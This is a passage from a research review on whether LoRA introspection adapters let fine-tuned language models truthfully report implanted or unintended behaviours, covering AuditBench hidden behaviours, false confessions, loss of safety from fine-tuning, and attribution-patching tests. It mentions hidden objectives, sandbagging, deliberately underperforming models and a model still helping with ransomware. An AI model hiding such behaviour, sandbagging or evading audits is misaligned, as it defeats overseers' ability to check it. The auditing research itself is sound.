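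Memorisation may explain some of the uneven results. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the adapter's training set from its published code, and it appeared to include two of the models with near-perfect hit rates, one of which inserts French phrases. They could not confirm that the released adapter used exactly that set. But when they trained the same French habit into a model with different LoRA settings, the hit rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. The adapter's success therefore depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned, not just on what it had learned to do.

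An alternative method trains a new adapter for each model. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and uses this as the direction of the behaviour. The adapter learns to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and the share of invented reports fell to 29%. With a random direction, the model did not report the behaviour at all.

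Because this method uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might describe the data rather than the model. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of fine-tuning the model that switches to French. The data was the same at every stage, but the model's behaviour changed. The hit rate was at most 8% while the trigger had little effect on the model's language, and rose above 50% once the model reliably switched to French. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned. The method's main disadvantage is that an auditor needs the fine-tuning data, which a company may not release and an attacker certainly would not.

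Models can make false reports even without an adapter. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked unaltered Llama-3.3-70B yes-or-no questions about itself. It said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". On questions about four AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. It also falsely confessed on three of eleven questions about sandbagging. A leading yes-or-no question is easier to agree with than an open one, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the adapter's. But they suggest that Llama was a poor choice of model for testing whether self-reports are reliable.

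The adapter's training also affects which behaviours it reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added the benign roles to the training set, the average share of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on so many helpful models made the adapter less inclined to report harm. The AuditBench models were the same, so the change came from the adapter alone. An adapter biased towards reporting harm will produce more correct reports about harmful models, but probably also more false ones about harmless models.

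The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers trained adapters on every combination of seven of the eight categories, and only one combination omits the benign roles, so the 40.5% seems to come from a single adapter. They also note that results vary between training runs.

### Existing self-knowledge or a confessing role

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out self-knowledge that the fine-tuned model already has. Their main evidence is that even a very small adapter can be effective. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 LoRA at a single layer kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 LoRA at every layer. Adding a single vector at layer 20 produced 2.38 times as many correct reports as using no adapter.

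A fixed vector can't supply the details of each report, so the details must come from the fine-tuned model, as with the one-vector adapter of Pepper and colleagues. But a fixed vector can also make the model more likely to name unusual behaviours in general, and some of those guesses will be right. Scoring each report against other models' behaviours as well would show how many matches to expect by chance.

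Shenoy and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine a model that adds a caution label listing hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When they asked the model about its behaviour with the adapter off, words related to safety appeared at the middle layers but faded before the last one. With a rank-1 adapter on, these words persisted to the final layer and appeared in the answer. This is only one example, but it supports the idea that the information was already in the model and the adapter helped it reach the output.

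Single-layer LoRAs worked best at the middle layers. They did worse at early layers, where the higher-level features they probably rely on aren't available yet. They also did worse past the middle. The researchers think the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode", which has to start early enough for later layers to act on it.

Another interpretation is that in this mode the model is playing a character who confesses to strange habits. Such a character will name some habits whether or not the model has them. This would explain why the adapter makes ordinary Llama report behaviours it doesn't have, and why the reports depend so much on the behaviours in the adapter's training set.

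Small, preliminary experiments in August 2026 tested this idea on the released Llama adapter and some of the models with implanted quirks. The experimenters switched the adapter off and instead steered the models by adding a fixed direction to their activations. They used directions for roles such as spy and comedian, which other researchers had extracted from prompts unrelated to self-reports. Steering with the spy direction matched the adapter's detection rate, although the experimenters had expected it to suppress reports. Steering towards or away from the model's usual assistant character did not help, so not every change of role has this effect.

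The spy result fits both interpretations. It shows that a change of role can produce reports without any training on confessions. But the spy direction contains no information about the implanted quirks, so any correct details must already have been available in the model, as Shenoy and colleagues argue.

The test may also have been too easy. One model had learned to structure every explanation as a journey that returns to its starting point. When steered with the spy direction and asked what was unusual about it, the model described its conversations as journeys that come full circle. This could be a report of the habit or another instance of it. AuditBench behaviours are less likely to show up in this way, because most appear only in particular situations, but the experimenters did not test the spy direction on AuditBench. They also thought the adapter might still be better at avoiding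 false reports.

In another experiment, they wrote the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. With the adapter on, a misleading opening made models with real quirks stop reporting them correctly. Even a neutral opening led unaltered Llama to report a behaviour it did not have. The same thing happened without the adapter, so this weakness comes at least partly from Llama itself.

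Both interpretations can be partly right. The adapter may put the model into a role in which it names unusual behaviours, while the fine-tuned weights influence which ones it names. The report will usually be correct when that influence is strong, but when it is weak or absent, as in ordinary Llama, the adapter's training and the wording of the question may determine the answer.

Even a correct report could come from a trace of the fine-tuning topic that plays no part in the behaviour. In the caution-label model, the safety words at the middle layers might help produce the labels in ordinary answers, or they might only reflect that the model recently learned a lot about safety. To find out which, a researcher would have to alter the activations behind those words and see whether the labels and the report both change.

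## Reporting side effects of fine-tuning that nobody implanted

When researchers implant a behaviour, such as adding caution labels, the fine-tuning data is about the same subject as the correct report, so a trace of the data can be enough to produce that report. But auditors of real models often need to know about something that never appeared in the data. For example, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on ordinary customer-support conversations may want to know whether it has become more willing to help with fraud.

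Narrow fine-tuning also makes the subject of the data unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on random, unrelated web text. The average differences in activations at the first five tokens often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A language model given these clues identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adapters may therefore do better on narrowly trained test models than on ordinary ones.

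In *Looking in the Mirror* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained adapters to report unplanned changes in how readily a model complies with harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already shown that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals.

### Measuring the change

Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 LoRAs from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Of these, 121 were for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma-3-12B, and their uses include medical questions, translation and talking like a pirate. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its source model on 1,523 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks, sorted into 13 categories. Another language model scored every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For each model and category, the change is

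Δe = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the source model

A change smaller than 0.08 in either direction counts as "largely unchanged". Changes from 0.08 up to 0.60 count as "slightly" safer or riskier, and larger ones as "substantially" safer or riskier. Suppose Qwen averages 1.40 on fraud requests and a fine-tuned version averages 1.65. The change is +0.25, so the adapter learns to make that version report that it became slightly riskier on fraud. The label comes from comparing the two averages, so nobody has to know in advance what the fine-tuning did.

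The labels are less reliable in small categories. There are 327 requests about violence but only 20 about elections, so if two election responses each score one point higher, the average rises by 0.10 and the label becomes "slightly riskier". Scores can also change between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a safety benchmark five times on the same models and got noticeably different results.

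Some of the changes in the dataset were intended. Judging by their names, a few of the LoRAs were trained to refuse harmful requests, and one comes from a set of models deliberately trained to underperform.

### The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter

In each linear layer, a fine-tuned model computes W₀x + Δhᵢ, where W₀x is the source model's output for the input x and Δhᵢ is the update from the i-th fine-tuning LoRA. A standard introspection adapter adds a third term:

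h = W₀x + Δhᵢ + (α/r)BAx

The third term depends on x but not directly on Δhᵢ. The adapter can still pick up the fine-tuning indirectly, because x contains the updates from earlier layers, but they are mixed with everything else in the stream. Yoshida and colleagues expected side effects to leave only a weak signal, so their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, or DAIA, receives the source output and the update separately:

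h = W₀x + B[A_base LN(W₀x) ; A_Δ LN(Δhᵢ)]

LN subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A_base and A_Δ each reduce their input to eight numbers. The semicolon means that the two results are joined end to end, and B expands the combined vector to full width. The standard adapter has rank 16, so the two designs are about the same size.

Here is one layer with invented numbers, a width of four, one number per branch, and the learned scale and shift left out:

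1. The source output is W₀x = (3, 1, 1, 3). Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so LN gives (1, −1, −1, 1).
2. The fine-tuning update is Δh = (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so LN gives (1, 1, −1, −1).
3. With A_base = (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and A_Δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), each branch produces the number 1.
4. B multiplies the first number by (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and the second by (0, 0, 0, −0.4), then adds the results to get (0, 0, 0.1, −0.4).
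5. The layer outputs (3, 1, 1.1, 2.6).

The next table shows the same calculation for two other updates, assuming for comparison that a standard adapter adds (0, 0, 0.1, 0) for this x.

| Fine-tuning update Δh | Output with standard adapter | Output with DAIA |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | (3.2, 1.2, 1.1, 3) | (3, 1, 1.1, 2.6) |
| (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2) | (3, 1, 1.3, 3.2) | (3, 1, 1.1, 3.4) |
| (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) | (3.02, 1.02, 1.1, 3) | (3, 1, 1.1, 2.6) |

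The standard adapter adds the same vector every time, while DAIA's contribution depends on the update. But DAIA's formula omits the usual Δhᵢ term, so while the model writes its report, the fine-tuning can affect it only through the eight numbers that A_Δ extracts at each layer. The reporting model therefore differs more from the model that acted than it would with a standard adapter.

The last row also shows that LN makes a faint update as visible as a strong one but discards the update's size. If someone turned a fine-tuning LoRA down to a tenth of its strength, the model would behave much more like its source, yet by this formula DAIA would give almost the same report. Implementations usually add a small constant when dividing, so an extremely faint update would still be less visible. Removing LN did not improve the reports of "slight" and "substantial" changes in the researchers' tests,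 perhaps because few of the downloaded models differ only in strength.

### Results on new models and categories

The adapters trained on nine of the categories. The researchers held out the other four (financial harm, sexual content, copyright and elections) for testing, along with 12 Qwen models and 9 Gemma models. The table shows how often, in percent, each method correctly reported whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same.

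| | New models, Qwen | New models, Gemma | New categories, Qwen | New categories, Gemma | Both new, Qwen | Both new, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 72.8 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned model, no adapter | 10.5 | 13.2 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| Probe | 85.4 | 67.1 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 57.0 | 51.7 |
| Standard adapter | 83.5 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 47.0 |
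| DAIA | 83.2 | 75.8 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 49.3 |

The models without an adapter did worse than random guessing, which would score 33.3%, partly because the grading program rejected any answer that did not contain exactly one of the five label phrases. The low scores are therefore a poor measure of how much information these models have about themselves.

Yoshida and colleagues report that DAIA beat the standard adapter on average in all three settings. On new models in familiar categories, DAIA averaged 70.2 across accuracy and F1 scores, compared with 64.7 for the standard adapter. Nearly all of that lead comes from Gemma, where it was about ten points, compared with half a point on Qwen. The Gemma test covered nine models in nine categories, or 81 combinations. DAIA's accuracy lead on Gemma amounts to about 12 of these combinations, and combinations from the same model are not independent.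 When the categories were new, DAIA's average lead was at most 1.3 points.

The probe is a small classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the question. It averaged 66.0 on new models, slightly better than the standard adapter. Yoshida and colleagues accept that adapters may do little more than classify internal states in a simple way, and expect a larger difference when a model has to describe its changes in its own words.

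To create reference reports on side effects that nobody implanted, GPT-5.6 Luna compared the source and fine-tuned models' responses and wrote ten reports for each model and category. The adapters trained on these reports and then wrote their own about new models or categories, and a language model graded the results. Both adapters did better than the untrained models. DAIA's reports were more precise than the standard adapter's in every setting and covered more of the reference findings in all but one.

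However, some of the correct details may be common to many Qwen models. In one example, DAIA's report on cyberattacks earned full marks and mentioned that the model still wrote ransomware negotiation messages and reassured users that malicious Office macros were safe. These responses answer particular benchmark requests, and the reference report says the model "still" helped with ransomware, so the original Qwen probably gave that help too. An adapter trained on reports about 99 other Qwen models could mention such failures without detecting them in this one. Grading each report against another model's references would test this.

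### Where the model forms its verdict

To find out where the verdict arises, Yoshida and colleagues used activation patching on Qwen models with DAIA attached. They supplied the opening "I became slightly" and measured the model's preference for the next word:

m = log p("safer") − log p("riskier")

They then copied an activation from a donor run that favoured one word into a target run that favoured the other, and calculated how much of the difference it carried over:

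R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_donor − m_target)

If the target scores −2, the donor +2 and the patched run +1, then R = 3/4. The researchers repeated this for each layer and module, at four token positions from just before "I" to just after "slightly".

The largest effects came from late layers at the last position, immediately before the verdict. They were strongest in the MLP modules, which process each token position separately. Copying the source weights' output W₀x there had much more effect than copying DAIA's output. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the source model's late layers form the verdict, while the adapters prepare the representations those layers use.

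This does not mean that the verdict comes from the source model's own knowledge, because the input x to a late layer includes everything DAIA added at earlier layers. Copying W₀x therefore also copies the effects of those additions. Large effects just before the answer are also unsurprising, because the information needed to choose a word must be present by then. Switching DAIA off in only the early or only the late layers would help show where it contributes.

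The researchers also patched DAIA's two inputs separately. Copying the update Δh had a clear effect in the late layers, while copying the source output had little effect. They suggest that DAIA did not need detailed information about the source model, which was the same throughout training. The source output does seem to matter in some way, though, since accuracy on new categories fell from 66.9% to 54.4% when they trained a version of DAIA that received Δh in both branches.

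How much evidence the patching provides about self-knowledge depends on how the two runs differed, which Yoshida and colleagues describe in two ways. In the first, a single fine-tuned model answers about two categories, one in which it became safer and one in which it became riskier. An adapter that had learned only which categories usually get riskier could produce the same pattern. In the second, both runs receive the same text, so the fine-tuned model must be what differs. That comparison would be more informative because the category could not explain the difference.

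### Reading the change or recognising the type of fine-tuning

Even an adapter that uses the update may not be detecting a loss of safety. It could recognise that someone fine-tuned the model on, say, general instructions, and report the change that usually follows. That guess would often be right. In experiments with *HyperSafe* (2026), a method for restoring safety, LoRA fine-tuning raised average rates of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, and instruction-following and commonsense data did the most damage. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did far less harm than training it on human-written answers to the same questions.

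The type of fine-tuning can also be detectable in the weights. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRAs for a small Llama model. A simple classifier using only their weights could identify whether training had rewarded harmful or unhelpful answers. Among 24 of the LoRAs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Evidence from more varied data is weaker. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identified the subject area of unfamiliar training datasets from the weights 41.7% of the time, where chance was 20%, but the margin of error included chance.

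A detector that relies on such marks can fail badly on a new training method. Paul's classifier learned from LoRAs trained on preference pairs. It rated every LoRA made by a different method, which inserts a direction into the weights, as healthier than all the preference-pair LoRAs, even though the LoRAs made by the new method left the model unable to write coherent text.

One of Yoshida and colleagues' controls, always giving the most common answer, is a weak baseline because it ignores the category. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that simple classifiers given only the input could match models' predictions about their own activations, and argues that a test of introspection should therefore not be solvable from the input alone. Here the question names a category, so a fair comparison would be the most common answer for each category.

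One of the DAIA variants comes close to providing that comparison. It receives the source output in both branches, so by the formula no information about the fine-tuning reaches it, and it must give the same answer for every model. These are its results for Qwen, averaged over three training runs:

| | DAIA, accuracy | DAIA, F1 | Without the update, accuracy | Without the update, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
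| New models | 72.6 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| New categories | 66.9 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Both new | 56.3 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 32.3 |

F1 is averaged over the three answers, so a method can't score well by always answering "unchanged". On new models in familiar categories, the variant that could not tell the models apart had a slightly higher F1 score than DAIA. Apparently, information about which categories usually change was enough to reach that score. DAIA's accuracy was 12 points higher than the variant's, but at 72.6% it was no better than always giving the most common answer in the earlier table. The two sets of runs may not be directly comparable.

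DAIA's advantage was clearer on new categories. With familiar models, it could have learned from the other nine categories that a particular model had become riskier in general. That can't explain its 11-point lead on both measures when the models were new too. This lead is the best evidence that DAIA gets useful information from the update. But there were only 48 combinations of new Qwen models and new categories, and DAIA would have the same advantage if it recognised a type of fine-tuning that weakens safety in general.

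Testing on held-out models doesn't rule this out, because the training and test sets contain similar types of fine-tuning. In the published lists, no uploader has models in both sets, which keeps the adapter from being tested on later versions of a model it was trained on. But one Qwen test model has almost the same name as an activation oracle in the training set, and another is a checker of programming solutions from the same project as two training models. The training set is also less varied than its size suggests, since two uploaders supplied 32 of its 99 Qwen models.

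A more direct control would be to fine-tune several models on the same data and compare those that ended up with different levels of safety. An adapter that recognises only the type of fine-tuning would produce the same report for all of them. Fraser and colleagues found that one Llama model, fine-tuned with the same data and settings, complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. If the extra 9% of responses went from complete refusal to full compliance, the difference would be 0.36 on Yoshida and colleagues' scale, more than four times the threshold for a slight change. Some of that range comes from random sampling of the answers, so researchers would have to measure each model repeatedly.

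## Testing whether a report and the behaviour share an internal cause

An adapter such as DAIA could correctly report that a model became riskier without drawing on whatever made it riskier. Testing for this requires comparing the causes of the report with the causes of the behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed a way to do this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They use LoRA adapters to teach a model preferences, not how to explain itself. They then ask the model to state its preferences, and check whether the parts of the adapter that determine the model's choices also determine its answer.

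Atkinson and colleagues call a report "faithful" when it is merely accurate, and use "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

### Learning preferences from choices

The task comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with its own type of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's options always differed in the same five attributes, and the character had a random weight for each one. The training data showed which option the character chose, but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

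Because the weights are random, a model can't use common sense to guess them; a character is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The separate conversation keeps the model from inferring the weights from its earlier choices. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models' reports, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

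Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, where GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The researchers did not test what produced the reports.

Atkinson and colleagues used the same task with open-weight models, whose internals they could examine. A character gives an option x the score

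U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, between −100 and 100, and the fraction rescales the attribute to run from 0 to 1. The character chooses the option with the higher score. In one prompt, the model has to choose a hotel for Prometheus. Here are the two hotels, with invented weights and ranges:

| Attribute | Range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | A's points | B's points |
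|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles from the centre | 0–10 | 100 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 28 | 49 |
| Room size (square feet) | 200–500 | −50 | 458 | 428 | −43 | −38 |
| Guest rating | 0–5 | 50 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 40 | 31 |
| Noise (decibels) | 30–80 | 20 | 37 | 46 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Age (years) | 0–50 | −75 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | | | | 27.8 | 45.4 |

Hotel A's points for noise, for example, are 20 × (37 − 30)/50 = 2.8. Prometheus chooses hotel B, although hotel A is more central, larger, better rated, quieter and newer. An accurate report would give the weights as 100, −50, 50, 20 and −75.

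For each character, Atkinson and colleagues estimate the weights the model uses by fitting a logistic regression to its choice probabilities in 16 decisions. They average the weights it states over 24 requests. Choice accuracy is the correlation between the estimated weights and the target weights, and report accuracy is the correlation between the estimated weights and the stated ones. A model that learned the wrong weights but described them correctly would therefore have high report accuracy. Each correlation compares only five weights, so it is noisy for a single character, but the average over 100 characters is much less noisy.

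### Reports that improve long after choices

The researchers trained rank-8 LoRAs on Qwen3 models of five sizes. Before training, all but the smallest model described their preference weights better than chance, probably because they used common sense both to choose and to report. After training, every model followed the random preferences with a choice accuracy of about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative report accuracy, meaning they tended to report the preferences backwards.

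The researchers then tried other training settings for the largest model. These are the results at two points in the same run:

| Training step | Choice accuracy | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With 32 examples per step, the model had trained on about 320 choices per character by step 1,000 and 960 by step 3,000. None of the examples contained a report. Between those steps, choice accuracy rose by only 0.10, while report accuracy more than tripled.

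This delay may not be typical. The researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of choice and report accuracy at step 2,000, so they selected the run partly for its accurate reports. They also trained Gemma-4 models. Only some runs of the 31-billion-weight version produced both accurate choices and accurate reports, and in those runs the two accuracies rose together.

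The delay also depends on requiring the model to answer immediately. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing before reporting, its report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests that the model could already access its preferences early in training, though not when answering directly. It may have generated a few hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them.

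### Where the adapter holds the preferences

To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another of the 64-layer model, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. They measured how well the choices and reports still matched the target weights. If removing the adapter from the first 40 layers destroys the preferences but removing it from the first 30 does not, then much of what the preferences depend on lies between layers 30 and 40. The removals affected the model with accurate reports five or six layers earlier than the model with inaccurate ones. A Gemma-4 adapter with accurate reports also held its preferences in relatively early layers.

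The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference enters the residual stream before the layers that put such information into words. If those layers are around layer 45, a preference that the adapter adds at layer 50 can still change the choice between A and B, but it enters too late for the model to report it as a stated weight.

The researchers tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which had not learned to report accurately with an adapter on every layer. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, choice accuracy still reached at least 0.75 and the reports became much more accurate. Having fewer trainable parameters doesn't explain the improvement, because adapters on only the later layers did not help. Report accuracy was about zero when the first 20 or more layers had no adapters, and negative when the first 5, 10 or 15 had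 none.

An adapter that skips only the first five layers can still use layers 6 to 20, yet its reports were wrong, so access to suitable layers isn't enough to make reports accurate. When later layers are also available, the adapter may learn to rely on them instead, perhaps because a change close to the output can easily alter the model's choice.

Research on two-hop questions offers a parallel. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models sometimes identify the intermediate entity at a layer too late for the second step, and that copying the late activation back into an earlier layer often led to the right answer. But in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers forced a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and the model still failed to combine them.

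Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a similar advantage for restricted adapters. They trained Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, then asked it to describe the function. A LoRA on a single early or middle layer could produce correct descriptions, while a LoRA on all layers almost never did. They suspect that the larger adapter overfits. Overfitting alone would not explain the results of Atkinson and colleagues, whose small late-layer adapters also failed. They do not establish why the preferences move to earlier layers during training.

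### Attribution patching

Two kinds of output can depend on the same layers without depending on the same information. A closer test has to measure how much each part of the adapter contributes to the choices and to the reports. Activation patching does this directly. If M is some measure of the model's output, and a researcher changes an activation a by δ, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each part needs its own run of the model. An adapter on Qwen3-32B acts on seven weight matrices in each of 64 layers, or 448 in all, and each matrix has at least hundreds of outputs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from the slope of M, using the same backward pass that training uses:

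Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly. Suppose M(a) = a² and a goes from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at the starting point is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, not in the part the researcher changes. *AtP* (2024) describes two cases where the method misses important parts. In one, attention is so concentrated on certain tokens that a small change has almost no effect, although a large one would. In the other, positive and negative effects cancel.

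Averaging the slope along the way reduces the error. In the example, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct answer, 4 × 2 = 8. Atkinson and colleagues do this at seven adapter strengths β, spaced between off and fully on. At each strength, they measure how far the model's predictions are from those with the full adapter:

L(β) = KL(full adapter ‖ adapter at strength β)

The relevant prediction is the letter A or B for a choice, and the digits of the stated weights for a report. Each adapter output's score is its size multiplied by the effect a small change in it would have on L. The researchers average these scores over the seven strengths and 50 prompts, and sum them over all token positions.

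This produces one long list of scores for choices, c, and another for reports, r. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (c · r)/(‖c‖ ‖r‖)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, whose scores for choices are (3, 4, 0). If their scores for reports are (4, 3, 0), the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If their scores for reports are (0, 0, 5), the similarity is 0, because different parts contribute to the choices and the reports.

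The formula doesn't use correct answers, so in principle a researcher could apply it to a report in a language nobody can read. For the same reason, a high score can't guarantee that a report is true. If a model stated every weight with the wrong sign, its choices and reports could still depend on exactly the same parts of the model. Atkinson and colleagues describe high similarity as sufficient evidence of accuracy. That may hold for the models they compared, but they give no scores for the smaller models that reported their preferences backwards.

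### Thirty-two pairs of adapters

The main experiment compares adapters that make similar choices but differ in the accuracy of their reports:

1. The researchers freeze two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with the adapter from step 1,000 and one with the adapter from step 3,000.
2. They pick a character that neither version has seen and train a small rank-2 adapter on top of each, for 24 steps, with the same data, settings and starting values.
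3. They keep the pair if both adapters have a choice accuracy of at least 0.9 and usually give a report in the required format. Report accuracy must be below 0.3 on the early version and above 0.9 on the late one.
4. They calculate the attribution similarity of each small adapter.

The frozen versions can already do the general parts of the task, such as recognising that the prompt asks for a choice, so the small adapter mostly has to supply the new character's preferences.

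Across 32 pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, scores for both choices and reports peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, scores for reports also peaked at layer 38, but scores for choices peaked at layer 49, as the early-layer hypothesis predicts.

The result does not depend on the strict selection of pairs. With ten randomly chosen pairs and no selection by accuracy, the difference was still 0.21. The number of adapter strengths matters more. The difference was 0.10 with three strengths, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven, so a test with too few strengths could miss most of the difference.

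### A causal check on the scores

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened on the adapters. They ranked an adapter's matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top k, and measured how much of the adapter's effect remained on the other task:

share recovered = 1 − KL(full ‖ top k)/KL(full ‖ none)

For example, if the model's predictions differ from the full adapter's by 2.0 with the whole adapter off, and by 0.5 with only the top 20 matrices on, those 20 matrices recover 75% of the effect. Recovering the same share took 8 to 12 times fewer matrices in accurate reporters than in inaccurate ones. The matrices that matter most for an accurate reporter's choices therefore also produce much of the adapter's effect on its reports, and vice versa.

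But randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the accurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues see this as a sign that the two tasks share more weights. It could also mean that the later frozen version needs only a weak signal from the small adapter to behave as it would with the whole adapter on. In that case, part of the 8- to 12-fold difference would not be due to shared weights. Ranking the matrices by one task and measuring recovery on the same task would show how large that part is.

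Even if the choice and the report both depend on the same matrix, that matrix might affect the choice through Prometheus's preference for distant hotels and the report through something else. The rank of 2 makes this less likely, because each matrix can add only combinations of two directions to the activations. A more specific test would reverse only the preference for distance and check whether the choices and the stated weight for distance both reverse.

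### How far the score separates individual models

The two groups' scores overlap, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, about one accurate reporter in six would score below the inaccurate group's average, and a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to tell groups apart rather than to judge a single model, and say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report.

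Some of the models that report accurately but score low may be what the researchers call correct confabulators. Such a model reports the right weights through a mechanism that plays no part in its choices. One example is the loan officer's adapter, which always gives the postcode as the reason and happens to be right. A low score could also come from errors in the attribution estimates. A researcher could distinguish the two by disabling the parts of the model that drive its choices. A correct confabulator would still report the old weights after its choices had changed.

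A bigger difficulty is that every accurate reporter in the main experiment uses the later frozen version of the model, and every inaccurate one uses the earlier version. The adapters in the 32 pairs share only two backbones, and the later one had three times as much training. Longer training might make the two tasks use the same parts of the model for reasons unrelated to report accuracy.

Another experiment avoids this problem by using only the version from step 1,000, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Across 100 characters, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was 0.197 (interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Noise in the accuracy of individual characters would weaken the measured correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger. But this is the fairest comparison in the paper,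 and it shows a much weaker relationship than the difference between the two groups suggested.

The task is also unusually simple. The preferences are five numbers in a linear formula, and the researchers know the right answer because they wrote it. A model's reason for refusing a loan might not fit a formula this simple.

### Causal bypassing

A fine-tuned model can report its behaviour correctly because the fine-tuning produced the behaviour and the report separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Both had worked on the original preference experiments, which are open to the same objection. In the version they want to establish, a report depends on the preference:

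fine-tuning → preference → report

With causal bypassing, there are two separate paths:

fine-tuning → preference → choices

fine-tuning → stored statement → report

Training a model to take risks may also teach it "I am risk-seeking" as a stored fact. If the model then stopped taking risks, it would still say this. Morris and Plunkett argue that such stored knowledge is likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, since training can't supply a correct statement for every situation. A model that draws on the preference itself has a better chance of reporting correctly there.

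A report can be correct whether it comes from a stored statement or from the preference itself. Attribution similarity can distinguish these cases if the statement and the preference occupy different parts of the adapter. If they share the same matrices, the similarity score may be high in both cases.

One internal change can also cause both the behaviour and the report without the report depending on the preference. Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA trained on risky or safe choices acts almost like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. The vector changes both the choices and the model's description of itself. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B on risky choices, and the model described itself as risk-seeking in every test response. A single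 vector extracted from the LoRA had the same effect.

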